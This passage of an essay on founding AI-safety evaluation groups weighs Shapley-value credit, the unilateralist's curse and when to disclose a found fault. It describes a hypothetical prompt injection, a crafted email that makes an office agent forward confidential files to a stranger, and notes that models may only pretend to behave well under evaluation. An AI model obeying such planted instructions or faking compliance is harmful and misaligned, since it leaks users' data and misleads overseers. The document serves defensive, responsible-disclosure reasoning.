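One commenter objected that Kidd's advice would produce "the 5th evals company" (evals are tests of AI models). The commenter argued that people should found something where everyone else is failing to act, and that a group won't find such a gap by asking the field what is missing. Kidd replied that only three or four sizeable evaluation organisations existed to test many large, constantly changing models, and that they could specialise in areas such as biological risks, cyberattacks and manipulation. He would not worry if someone duplicated Apollo or METR, since competition can be good.

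Suppose the models in use have 100 faults and the host's tests find 60. A second organisation that runs the same tests finds no new ones. If it instead finds 60 by methods unrelated to the host's, about 24 of them should be new, because it would catch 60% of the 40 that the host missed. A much weaker group that finds only 30 faults, but looks mainly where nobody else does, might find 20 new ones, nearly as many as the strong organisation with unrelated methods.

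A second organisation doing the same work has some value. If two teams get the same result independently, a regulator has more reason to believe it, and if one of them closes, the work goes on. But confirming a result usually doesn't require a whole organisation, and the established organisation could commission it under contract.

Different methods matter a good deal in this field because the existing ones are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the settings in which a model was tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results get less accurate as they move from single models to many agents acting together. A fifth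 organisation that used the standard methods would share these weaknesses, but one that found a better way to predict how agents behave in real use would meet a need, even with only three people.

A neglected method doesn't always require a new organisation. If the established organisation would adopt the group's approach after one conversation, founding a new one adds only what the group would do better or sooner. The group should have that conversation before deciding to found one.

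### What independence from AI companies is worth

A second organisation can also be worth having because regulators and the public trust it more. Demand for outside evaluators rose suddenly in autumn 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI soon promised the same. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the companies were looking to a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, but nobody had settled who would pay these groups or what they would be allowed to see.

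In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Under the terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. In return, Anthropic expects deep expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can fail when a model only pretends to behave well. It also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it for money or operations.

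The four would find it easier to avoid holding Anthropic shares than to show the required expertise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators that the company is setting up, with METR so far alone at the top. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A new team without a record could hardly expect to start above that tier, and needing permission to publish would defeat a plan to inform regulators.

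Even large evaluators can have business ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. CNBC reports that two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed around the start of October believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, outsiders who depend on a company for access have reason to avoid annoying it.

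This makes independent testing more valuable, but the host in the example is already outside the companies. Founding a second non-profit would make the four independent only of the host. That matters if the host takes money from an AI company, or if its access agreements restrict what it can publish. If neither is true, a regulator has no reason to trust the four more than the host, and may well trust them less because it has never heard of them.

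The four could offer a different kind of independence by testing only released products, through accounts that any customer can open. They would see faults later than METR does and could not examine how the models were trained, but no company could demand approval of their report in exchange for early access. The host may be unwilling to do this work because it fears losing access that its other tests need. In that case, the four would have a good reason to stay separate.

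### Local courses when BlueDot exists

The same issues arise in training. People who want to run local courses are often told to send participants to BlueDot's online courses instead. In March 2025 an organiser who had built up groups in Hungary called this one of the most harmful ideas in common circulation. BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and each of the longer courses ran only about every three months. The Hungarian group's online course had taken people who had been rejected by BlueDot or had missed its deadline.

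The organiser also argued that local groups can grow into new organisations. A student group in Paris led to ML4Good and CeSIA, both now independent organisations, and BlueDot itself grew out of a group in Cambridge. These examples show that a course can have value beyond the people it teaches, but they are successes picked from memory, so they don't show how often local groups lead to anything.

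A researcher outside this line of work disagreed, arguing that technical AI safety isn't a local problem and that people do more good by filling gaps than by copying an organisation in a new town. He also doubted that newcomers would be more receptive to a local course than to the best one available. Another critic thought that BlueDot probably cost less per participant, so a local course would have to advance careers much further to be as cost-effective. It's also easy to overlook the funder's time, since a small grant may take almost as long to assess as a large one.

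A member of BlueDot's team wrote that it was a mistake to avoid doing something because someone else was doing it, and that BlueDot, a tiny team with a narrow task, would improve if it had a rival. The remark carries some weight because an established organisation has little to gain from saying this.

The value of a local course depends largely on whether BlueDot's course is full. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that BlueDot's course raises a participant's chance of entering the field by ten percentage points and a local course raises it by six. Twenty people take the local course, and twelve of them would otherwise have taken BlueDot's. If BlueDot has empty places, those twelve lose four points each and the other eight gain six. The loss and the gain are both 0.48 of a career, so the local course adds nothing overall. If BlueDot is full, it gives the twelve places to people it would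 have rejected. If they benefit as much as its usual participants, BlueDot's total stays the same and the local course adds 20 × 0.06, or 1.2 careers.

If BlueDot reaches none of the twenty, because they dislike online courses or have never heard of it, the local course adds 1.2 careers even when BlueDot has room. An organiser in Budapest should therefore ask BlueDot how many good applicants it still turns away, since the 2025 rates may be out of date, and then ask her own participants what they would have done without the course. Another organiser, who had run a national group and taught for BlueDot, expected the answer to vary greatly by place, and thought groups at leading universities and in cities such as London, Washington and Brussels had the best chance of competing.

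### Finding out whether there is a gap

A small group can do most of the necessary checking in about two weeks.

1. *List who does the work.* The four should start with the evaluation organisations in public directories and add company teams, government institutes and university groups, which directories often miss. For each they note what it tests, how, for whom and with what access. Searching by question ("who tests whether agents exceed their permissions?") works better than searching by label, because a university security group may do the work without calling it AI safety. They should also ask funders and fellowship programmes about projects that have not started yet.

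2. *Ask them what they will not do.* "Is this a good idea?" invites politeness. The four should ask each organisation whether it will do this work in the next twelve months and, if not, why. An organisation that has no staff for it might hire the four. One that cannot do it because of an agreement with an AI company has pointed to a gap that only a separate body can fill. If it has tried the idea and dropped it, the four need to hear what went wrong. If it thinks the idea worthless, they should ask for the reason and take it to someone who disagrees. Kidd says that many founders and funders carry around long lists of things they want someone to build, so it is worth asking for those lists too.

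3. *State what would be missing without the group.* One sentence is enough, and it should name a user and a date. "There would be less testing of AI agents" is true of almost any group and fits joining the host just as well. A better version is: "By next June, no regulator would have a published test of whether the agents now on sale to public offices stay within their permissions, by anyone who doesn't need the makers' approval." The four should send it to the host and to two likely users. If the host replies that it will publish such a test in March, they have lost two weeks and can ask to help with it. If the host says that its agreements rule the test out, and a regulator says when it would need the results, the four have found a gap. They still have to find out whether they are the right people to fill it.

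## Dividing credit when the work takes several groups

The test that the four want to publish may also need the host. The four have the method, while the host has the computers to run it on every agent that public offices buy, and regulators already read what the host publishes. Say the finished test is worth 100 invented units and neither group can produce anything useful without the other. Each can then truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 100, because all of that value would be lost without its contribution. A funder who adds up the figures in their two annual reports will double count the benefit, getting 200 units where there are only 100.

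The opposite happens if either could do the whole job. Suppose the host has an equally good method, the group has found its own computers and readers, and a second copy of the test is worth nothing. If either one dropped out, the result would still be 100, so each can claim only 0. The funder who adds up their claims gets 0, even though the test is worth 100.

Sempere's *Shapley values* illustrates the point with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented it at about the same time, and if either had never lived, the other would still have done so, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. The same applies to harm. If ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the first release does all the damage, each of the ten can claim to have done none.

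Each of these claims correctly describes what would change if one party withdrew and everyone else carried on as before. But the host and the group could both drop the test, each expecting the other to publish it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a related error the second mistake in moral mathematics. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, describes it as thinking that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter.

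### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. If the participants join one at a time, the total rises by some amount as each one joins. A participant's share, called the *Shapley value*, is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

If the test needs both groups, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each group comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 50. If either group alone is enough, the first to arrive adds the full 100, so each again gets 50.

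Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the general formula. In slightly simpler notation it is

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

Here φᵢ is the share of participant *i*, *n* is the number of participants, and v(S) is the value that a coalition S can produce by itself. The sum runs over every coalition that includes *i*, and *s* is the number of members in each. The right-hand bracket is what *i* adds to the coalition. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of orders in which *i* is the one who completes it, since the other members can arrive beforehand in (s − 1)! orders and everyone else can arrive afterwards in (n − s)! orders, out of n! altogether. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.)

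Shapley started from three requirements. First, the shares must add up to the total, and anyone who never changes the total gets nothing. Second, renaming the participants must not change their shares. Third, if the participants cooperate on two separate pieces of work, each participant's share of the combined total must equal the sum of their shares from each piece. Shapley's formula is the only one that meets all three, so anyone who prefers a different division has to give up at least one of them.

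### A funder, a host and the group

We can also count the funder as a participant. The funder and the host together produce 60, the funder and the group produce 30, and all three produce 100. Every other combination produces 0, because the host and the group can't work without money and the funder doesn't test anything.

| Order of arrival | Funder adds | Host adds | Group adds |
|---|---|---|---|
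| Funder, host, group | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Funder, group, host | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Host, funder, group | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Host, group, funder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Group, funder, host | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Group, host, funder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 48.3 | 33.3 | 18.3 |

When the host arrives first, for example, it can do nothing alone. If the funder comes next, it raises the total from 0 to 60, and the group then raises it to 100.

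The formula gives the group's share more quickly. The group adds 30 when it joins the funder alone, with a weight of 1/6, and 40 when it joins the funder and host together, with a weight of 1/3, so its share is 5 + 13.3 = 18.3.

If each party instead claimed its counterfactual impact, the three could claim 210 between them, because the total falls by 100 without the funder, by 70 without the host and by 40 without the group. The funder has the largest share because the others depend on it completely, but that share would shrink if a second funder were ready to pay for the same work.

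### Whether to merge

To decide whether to merge with the host, the four need to know what would happen if they stayed separate. If the funder can pay for both separately, the host produces 60 and the group 30, a total of 90, and merging adds 10. If the funder can pay for only one and would choose the host, the total without a merger is 60, and merging adds 40. The group's share of the merged work is 18.3 in both cases, so the four can't decide from the share alone.

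Suppose the two teams merge but quarrel over methods, and together produce only 80. The group's Shapley value is then 11.7, which still looks like a contribution, even though the teams would have produced 10 more if funded separately.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the four should compare their share with and without the merger. With separate funding their share is 15, so a good merger raises it to 18.3 and a bad one lowers it to 11.7. That is right as far as it goes, because the formula splits any gain or loss from merging equally among the three participants. But the four must work out the totals before they can calculate the shares, and by then the totals have answered the question. (All of this assumes the same spending in each case.)

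The limit is even clearer in the two-group example, where each group gets 50 whether the test needs both groups or only one. If one group left, the whole result would be lost if the test needs both, but unaffected if it needs only one.

### Sempere's case and the objections

Sempere argues that people should maximise their Shapley value because their total impact can be lower when each maximises counterfactual impact. For example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they can fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each assumes that the other will contribute to the joint project, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 15 from joining it and 10 from funding a separate one. They therefore fund the joint project and produce 15 instead of the 20 they could have produced separately. If they maximised their Shapley values, they would fund the separate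 projects, because each would get credit for only half of the joint project's value, or 7.5. Sempere also gives an informal proof that people who maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together get the most from their money.

The trouble in this example comes from what Alice assumes about Bob. If he has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, she should complete it, because her $1,000 then produces 15 rather than 10. If he hasn't decided, she should phone him. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on Sempere's essay, would use Shapley values only while the other participants' decisions are still "live". The four can treat the host's signed contracts as fixed and discuss its plans for next year.

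A cruder way of sharing credit is a bad guide to action. Carter's *Dilemmas* explains the "share-of-the-total" view, which Parfit attacked. On this view, two friends who together save 100 lives get credit for 50 each. The blog essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) repeats one of Parfit's counterexamples. It takes four people to save 100 lives, and one of them could instead save 50 elsewhere by herself. Her equal share of the joint rescue is 25, so on this view she should leave, although 50 more people would die.

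The Shapley value does better here if the calculation includes the 50 she could save alone. She adds 50 if she arrives first, second or third and 100 if she arrives last. The average is 62.5, which is more than 50, so she stays. Parfit's argument therefore does not completely refute Sempere.

The discussion under Manheim's essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives a more damaging example. Three teams could each try to solve the same problem. Each has an independent 50% chance of success, each attempt costs 2, and a solution is worth 8 however many teams find it. On average, one attempt is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and two are worth 6 − 4 = 2, but three are worth only 7 − 6 = 1. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of a third. If each team enters whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three enter and together produce half of what one or two would have.

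Counterfactual reasoning can also go wrong here. If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it expects to make a difference only when both of them fail and it succeeds, which happens 12.5% of the time. That chance is worth 1 but taking part costs 2, so all three stay out and nobody solves the problem. Manheim's essay describes the same problem with three vaccine developers. Each has a 12.5% chance of making the difference, and these chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 87.5%.

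Teams with the same goal can talk and agree that one or two of them will try. Another commenter objected that real teams would compare their Shapley value per dollar with other uses of the money, rather than enter whenever it was above zero. That comparison would keep some teams out, but the teams still couldn't use it to decide which of them should stand aside.

In his essay, Manheim calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. A commenter replied that it can assign credit but can't help to choose which work to fund, and Manheim agreed that it was the wrong tool. He did not accept the commenter's alternative of modelling counterfactuals better, because he thought it only told people to get the correct answer, without explaining how to cooperate when they don't know what others will do. That is a fair complaint about donors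 who never speak to one another, but it matters less for four people who can talk to their host in the same city.

### Work that needs a minimum team

Estimates of marginal value can also mislead when a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise what they call "myopic marginalism", the habit of predicting what the next donation will achieve from what the last one achieved. They imagine a farmer with a field full of rocks, each of which takes two people to lift. If the farmer sees that the first worker moves nothing and concludes that the next won't either, he will never hire a second worker, even though two could lift the rocks together.

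Suppose the host wants to test every important new agent within two days of its release. This takes at least six people, because six jobs have to be done at once: building the tasks, running them, looking for security holes, checking the results, writing the report and dealing with the company. The service is worth 60 a year with six people and nothing with fewer, because each report would then come out after the next version of the agent.

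In this case, the four should join the host together or not at all. The host has two people on the service, and one, two or three more would add nothing, but four more would add 60, or 15 each. If the host fills only its two vacancies, it will have four people on the service and still get nothing from it. Past results would wrongly suggest that the service deserves no more staff, because its current two people have published nothing in time.

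The group can still compare totals. Suppose the four people's own plan is worth 35 and the host's two people would still produce nothing without them. The total is then 60 if the four join and 35 if they don't, so they should join. The mistake is to assume that four people add four times as much as one.

The comparison requires them to know the threshold. If the service might need five, six, seven or eight people, all equally likely, a team of six has only a half chance of being enough. Joining is then worth 30 on average, and their own plan looks better.

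Côté and Steuwer accept that thresholds are manageable when the fixed costs are known in advance, as with a water treatment plant, but they see attempts to change social norms as harder cases. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up, but nobody could have said beforehand how large that minority had to be. Shapley values don't help here, because calculating them requires knowing what every possible coalition would achieve. The four can estimate the threshold for the rapid testing service by asking people who run similar services how many staff they need, but the support needed to pass a new law on AI is harder to know in advance.

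A threshold is also a convenient excuse, because a project that is two people short of success has the same record so far as one that will never work. Côté and Steuwer themselves cite American research in which up to 75% of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. They suggest checking whether an organisation is well run, is open about its work and meets its own goals. The four should also ask the host which of the six jobs is going undone, because more staff probably won't help if nobody there can name one.

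### Which number to report

The four should compare totals when choosing between options. The Shapley value is more useful for reporting what they achieved, because a funder can add up the shares of everyone involved without counting anything twice. Authorship of the published test is a separate matter.

Even for reporting, the result depends on who counts as a participant. If the host and the group are both indispensable, each gets 50. If the group instead lists its four members separately and all of them are indispensable, each of the five participants gets 20, so the group's total rises to 80 without any extra work. Sempere found the same effect in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary ones. In *shapley values ii*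 (2020), Sempere outlines an impossibility theorem under which every way of attributing value is unsatisfactory in some respect. The host and the group should therefore agree on a list of participants before they see the results, and the simplest rule is one entry per organisation.

A group that reports only its Shapley value will also look worse than a rival that reports its full counterfactual impact. In the example with the funder, the group's Shapley value is 18.3 and its counterfactual impact is 40. The four could avoid this by reporting both, for example, "The funder, the host and our group produced work worth 100. Without us it would have been worth 60. Our share of the credit is 18." A funder deciding whether to renew the group's grant should compare the 40 it would lose with what else the money could do. In an annual report on everything it has funded, it should use the 18.

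## Checking what harm the group could do alone

The worst result of founding an organisation discussed so far is wasted work and money, but an independent group can also do damage. Suppose the security researcher finds that a carefully worded email makes a popular office agent forward confidential files to a stranger. If the four publish the email, public offices can protect themselves, but criminals can copy it before the agent's maker fixes the fault. The four think publication would do more good than harm. Four other teams have found the same fault, and each has decided to say nothing.

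Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why the four should worry about being the only ones in favour. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, harmful actions happen too often, a tendency they call the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

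### Why the most optimistic group decides

In the model, any of several actors can take an action without the others' consent, and the action has the same value whoever takes it. Every actor wants the common good but has to estimate the action's value. Each estimate has an independent random error and is as likely to be too low as too high. An actor takes the action if its own estimate is above zero.

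Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate may be very accurate, but the action happens if the highest estimate is above zero. The more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the truth. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five groups and a 10% chance of error, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring at least three of the five to agree cuts it to about 1%, but also blocks some good projects. If each group recognises a good project 60% of the time, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 99% to 68%.

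| Groups that must agree | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 34% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

Getting a second opinion provides most of the protection and has little downside, but requiring unanimity blocks nearly everything. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides when everyone has a veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do.

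The rule should be stricter when the possible harm is larger relative to the benefit. If good and harmful projects are equally common, requiring three groups to approve a project instead of one is worthwhile when a harmful project does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one does good. If nine projects in ten are good, the harm has to be nearly seven times the benefit. A project that might waste a few weeks therefore doesn't need a vote, but publishing the email probably does.

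### Three ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to apply it.

The simplest approach is for everyone who could act to share their data and reasoning first. This can fail because the actors don't know of one another, or because they still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is also dangerous. If the four sent the email to a large mailing list to ask whether to publish it, they would already have spread it widely.

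A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe if it were the only group in favour. Suppose that publication was as likely to be good as harmful before anyone studied the question. With the error rates above, the group's favourable judgement raises the chance that publication is good to 86%. If it then learned that four equally competent teams had studied the same question and decided against publishing, the chance would drop to 19%.

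Bostrom and colleagues express this as a threshold. In their example, where an estimate's typical error is 1, an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the action's value to be above 0.54 when one other actor could also go ahead, or above 1 when three others could. They doubt that people can do such calculations reliably, and point out that people seldom have a single number for an action's value.

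The third way is for each actor to keep their own opinion but let the group decide what happens. The actors can follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can guess how a vote would go and act on that guess. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

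A vote raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues mainly consider those able to carry out the project, who are fairly easy to identify. But this leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, as well as the people the project would affect.

### The case for acting alone

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. He imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. A start-up founder may also be wrong about a product that everyone else thinks is worthless, but society gains from having many people try.

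Armstrong says the curse matters most when there is a small chance of disaster, when regulation is weak and when the technology is new. He gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. How much the curse matters for the four varies from one action to the next. Security researchers have a well-known custom of telling a product's maker about a fault before publishing it, but no comparable custom governs what a small group tells a minister about AI.

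*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have done far more good than harm, citing Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It says that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold people back. Anyone who wants a project stopped should therefore name a specific harm, not merely invoke the curse.

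The demand for specifics is reasonable, but the examples are weaker evidence than they look. As one reader pointed out, the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Slaveholders and the people who helped Tubman disagreed about much more than the likely effects of an escape, so her case falls outside the model. The essay's examples are also famous successes, and most failures are forgotten.

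Bostrom and colleagues admit that, judging by history, it is not at all clear that the world would have been better if everyone had followed their principle. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas say the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

The 2013 version offers two explanations. People who acted alone may have been lucky, in which case the principle is still good advice. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to offset their deference. If that deference persists, removing the curse alone would make things worse. AI safety has some of this deference because a few funders and employers decide who gets paid to do the work. This gives the four a reason not to ask permission for everything, but it doesn't make publishing the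 email any safer.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, about the Vietnam War, shows why it matters who votes. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them, but the public might have voted in favour. If the four found that a company was hiding a dangerous fault, the company's staff would be the wrong people to vote on whether to disclose it.

### Which of the group's plans the model fits

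The model applies when any one of several groups could take an action alone, and the damage would fall on others or be hard to undo. Publishing a dangerous finding meets these conditions, and nobody can withdraw the email once criminals have copied it.

A reversible study that harms nobody if it fails does not meet these conditions. The four could run their tests on their own accounts, with invented files, and keep the results private. If the idea is bad, they lose only their own time. Such a study needs no vote and can go straight into the trial period, the limited time in which the group tests its plan. The group would decide separately whether to publish the results.

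Public campaigns fit the model if one group's campaign changes how politicians see the other groups. *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay by Leicht, describes a Democratic primary in New York in which one network of political funds spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, who supports AI safety, and a rival network spent heavily to defeat him. Bores lost. Leicht says such contests are scaring policymakers away from the subject of AI, including, presumably, many with no connection to either side.

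Even so, Leicht wants more independent groups. He thinks a handful of organisations in Washington have tied AI safety to one strategy and one set of allies, so the whole field suffers if that strategy is wrong. He also thinks a small cluster of organisations is easy for opponents to attack. Defenders of consolidation reply that a single well-funded strategy lets the field concentrate on the people who matter. They expect Democrats to lead on regulation and say no Democrat can build a majority against unions and child-safety groups. Leicht answers that extra money achieves little in heavily contested races and that developing a message for each political camp does more good.

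The disagreement depends partly on whom a failure harms. If a campaign aimed at conservative legislators fails quietly, the group that ran it bears the loss and others in the field learn from it, so five different attempts are better than one. But if a failed campaign makes legislators avoid every AI safety group, each new campaign puts the other groups at risk, and the unilateralist's curse applies.

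Direct approaches to governments have similar effects, and large organisations can get them wrong too. In 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives drafted a bill that would have strengthened federal rules on advanced AI but overridden many state laws. Several safety groups rejected it, and one of the most prominent, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. The safety advocates who wanted the bill could not stop the advertisements. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, wonders how many other politicians the groups' response frightened off, although he doubts that the bill would have passed anyway.

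An organisation of thirty people with one director counts as one decision-maker. If the four joined their host, the number of independent decision-makers in the earlier example would fall from five to four, and the chance of a harmful project from 41% to 34%. But a mistake by the host would probably do more damage than one by the four, because regulators already read what the host publishes.

Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. The calculation assumes independent errors, but colleagues read the same papers and often share a funder or a teacher. If all five groups took their view from the same expert and were wrong together 10% of the time, the chance that somebody acts would be only 10%, but requiring three to agree would not reduce it. Agreement among the four is therefore closer to one opinion than to four. A reader of the essay defending unilateral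 action sensibly concluded that people should form their opinions separately but take important actions together.

### Harms that can follow even when everyone agrees

A project can do harm even if nobody else objects to it. The harm most debated in the field is speeding up AI development. Hobbhahn argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that an organisation with less than about $50 million probably can't train models near the leading edge, but he accepts that some safety work, such as building agents to test them, also helps developers. He recommends weighing the likely benefits and harms in advance, consulting trusted outsiders, telling those who can fix a problem before telling everyone else, and choosing carefully which results to publish.

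The remedy is better than the $50 million threshold, because a small firm can speed up AI development without training a large model. AI companies now train models on *environments*, which are automatically scored practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them, and concluded that making these tasks had become a key bottleneck for improving models.

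In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka and Kidd argued about start-ups that sell such environments. Habryka guesses that these start-ups make things worse, though he is confident only that they don't make things much better. Kidd counted just two, Mechanize and Calaveras. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years.

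Kidd's count shows that such firms were rare in late 2025, but not how much harm each one does. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a 2025 discussion, raises the question of whether some products, possibly including training environments, do harm whatever their makers intend. One reply is that only a very small set of start-ups harms the world. *AI safety needs startups* (2026) says there are too few examples to conclude that safety companies usually abandon their mission. Its strongest example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now clearly speeds up development, although it has also argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. One company of Anthropic's size could matter more than a hundred small ones that kept to their mission.

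The four can't ignore this dispute, because their tests also consist of tasks and a way of scoring them. If they sell the tests to an AI company, the company can use them to train a more capable agent, and a high score will then be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that selling the tasks is harmless because someone else would soon have sold the company similar ones. Much the same excuse let ten groups releasing the same model each claim to have done no damage. The essay also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees and expects the progress that safety research accidentally causes to be a small part of total progress. That may well be true of safety research as a whole but false of a firm whose only product is training tasks.

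Safety research can also help people do harm. For example, a censor could use a technique that makes a model follow its maker's rules more closely. *Position* (2026) warns of this but opposes stopping alignment research, because poorly aligned models harm people too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether its method makes dangerous misuse easier. The four could write such an assessment in an afternoon.

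A more speculative worry is that safety findings slow down only the companies that act on them. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without government enforcement, this gives reckless companies an advantage over cautious ones. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) The essay accepts that this gap had not appeared when it was written, since the leading companies still had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. The four's plan relies on regulators reading the tests, which partly answers the objection if those regulators have the power to act.

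Poor tests can also make people less safe by reassuring them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, but safety research has to show that there are things nobody can make it do. Researchers should therefore try hard to disprove a safety claim before they believe it. On this view, a reader learns more from the 0.1% of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9%.

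Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions once in every 1,000 tasks. If the four run 200 tasks, they have an 82% chance of seeing no failure. A public office that reads "no failures found" might then give the agent 10,000 tasks a month, which would lead to about ten breaches a month on average. The four would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like the ones they tested, and an attacker will look for other kinds. Their report should state the number and kind of tasks, the highest failure rate consistent with the result, and what they did not try.

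A bad report might also make readers trust other testers less. If the four announce a serious fault that turns out to be an error in their own software, a regulator may take the host's next report less seriously. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay listed other risks of having many independent organisations, including leaks of dangerous information, conflict between organisations and collapses in staff mental health. The reader wanted new teams to be sub-organisations of established ones, fully controlled by the parent and with limited access to dangerous information.

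This would reduce the number of independent decisions. If twenty small teams each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the twenty teams belong to five parents that decide for them, the chance falls to 41%. The drawback is that a good project only one team has thought of would need approval from that team's parent, which it gets 60% of the time in the earlier example. A mistake by the team would also reflect more directly on the parent. Full control makes more sense for research on dangerous information than for a course or for tests that any customer could run.

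### A check before acting

The procedure below takes one or two weeks for most actions. It adapts the principle of conformity for a group that can't bring together everyone concerned.

1. *Split the plan into separate actions.* The four have at least five: running the test, telling the maker, warning public offices that a fault exists, publishing the email itself and briefing a regulator. The first needs no outside approval if it is legal and uses only their own accounts and invented files. Telling the maker follows an established custom. The check is for the other three.

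2. *Write one page on what could go wrong.* It should say who could suffer, how, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It should also say whether the work could help someone misuse a model or build a more capable one.

3. *Choose about five people who are likely to make different mistakes.* One should come from a team that could have taken the same action and hasn't. Another should represent those who would bear the harm, such as a security officer at a public office that uses the agent. The four also need an expert on the particular danger, someone from an allied group whose work might suffer, and someone outside their own circle of friends and funders. The maker's facts about the fault are important, but the maker has an obvious interest in silence and shouldn't have a vote.

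4. *Ask them separately.* Each should answer before hearing what the others think. "What would make this harmful, and would you go ahead?" is a better question than "Do you support us?" The four should describe the type of fault first and show the email only to people who need it to judge the danger and can keep it secret.

5. *Pass on every specific objection, then count.* An adviser may know something the rest don't, for instance that the maker can't repair older versions of the agent. The four should put that to the others, without the adviser's name if necessary, and ask again. For an action that nobody can undo, at least three of the five should be in favour. For one that the group could largely reverse, two may be enough.

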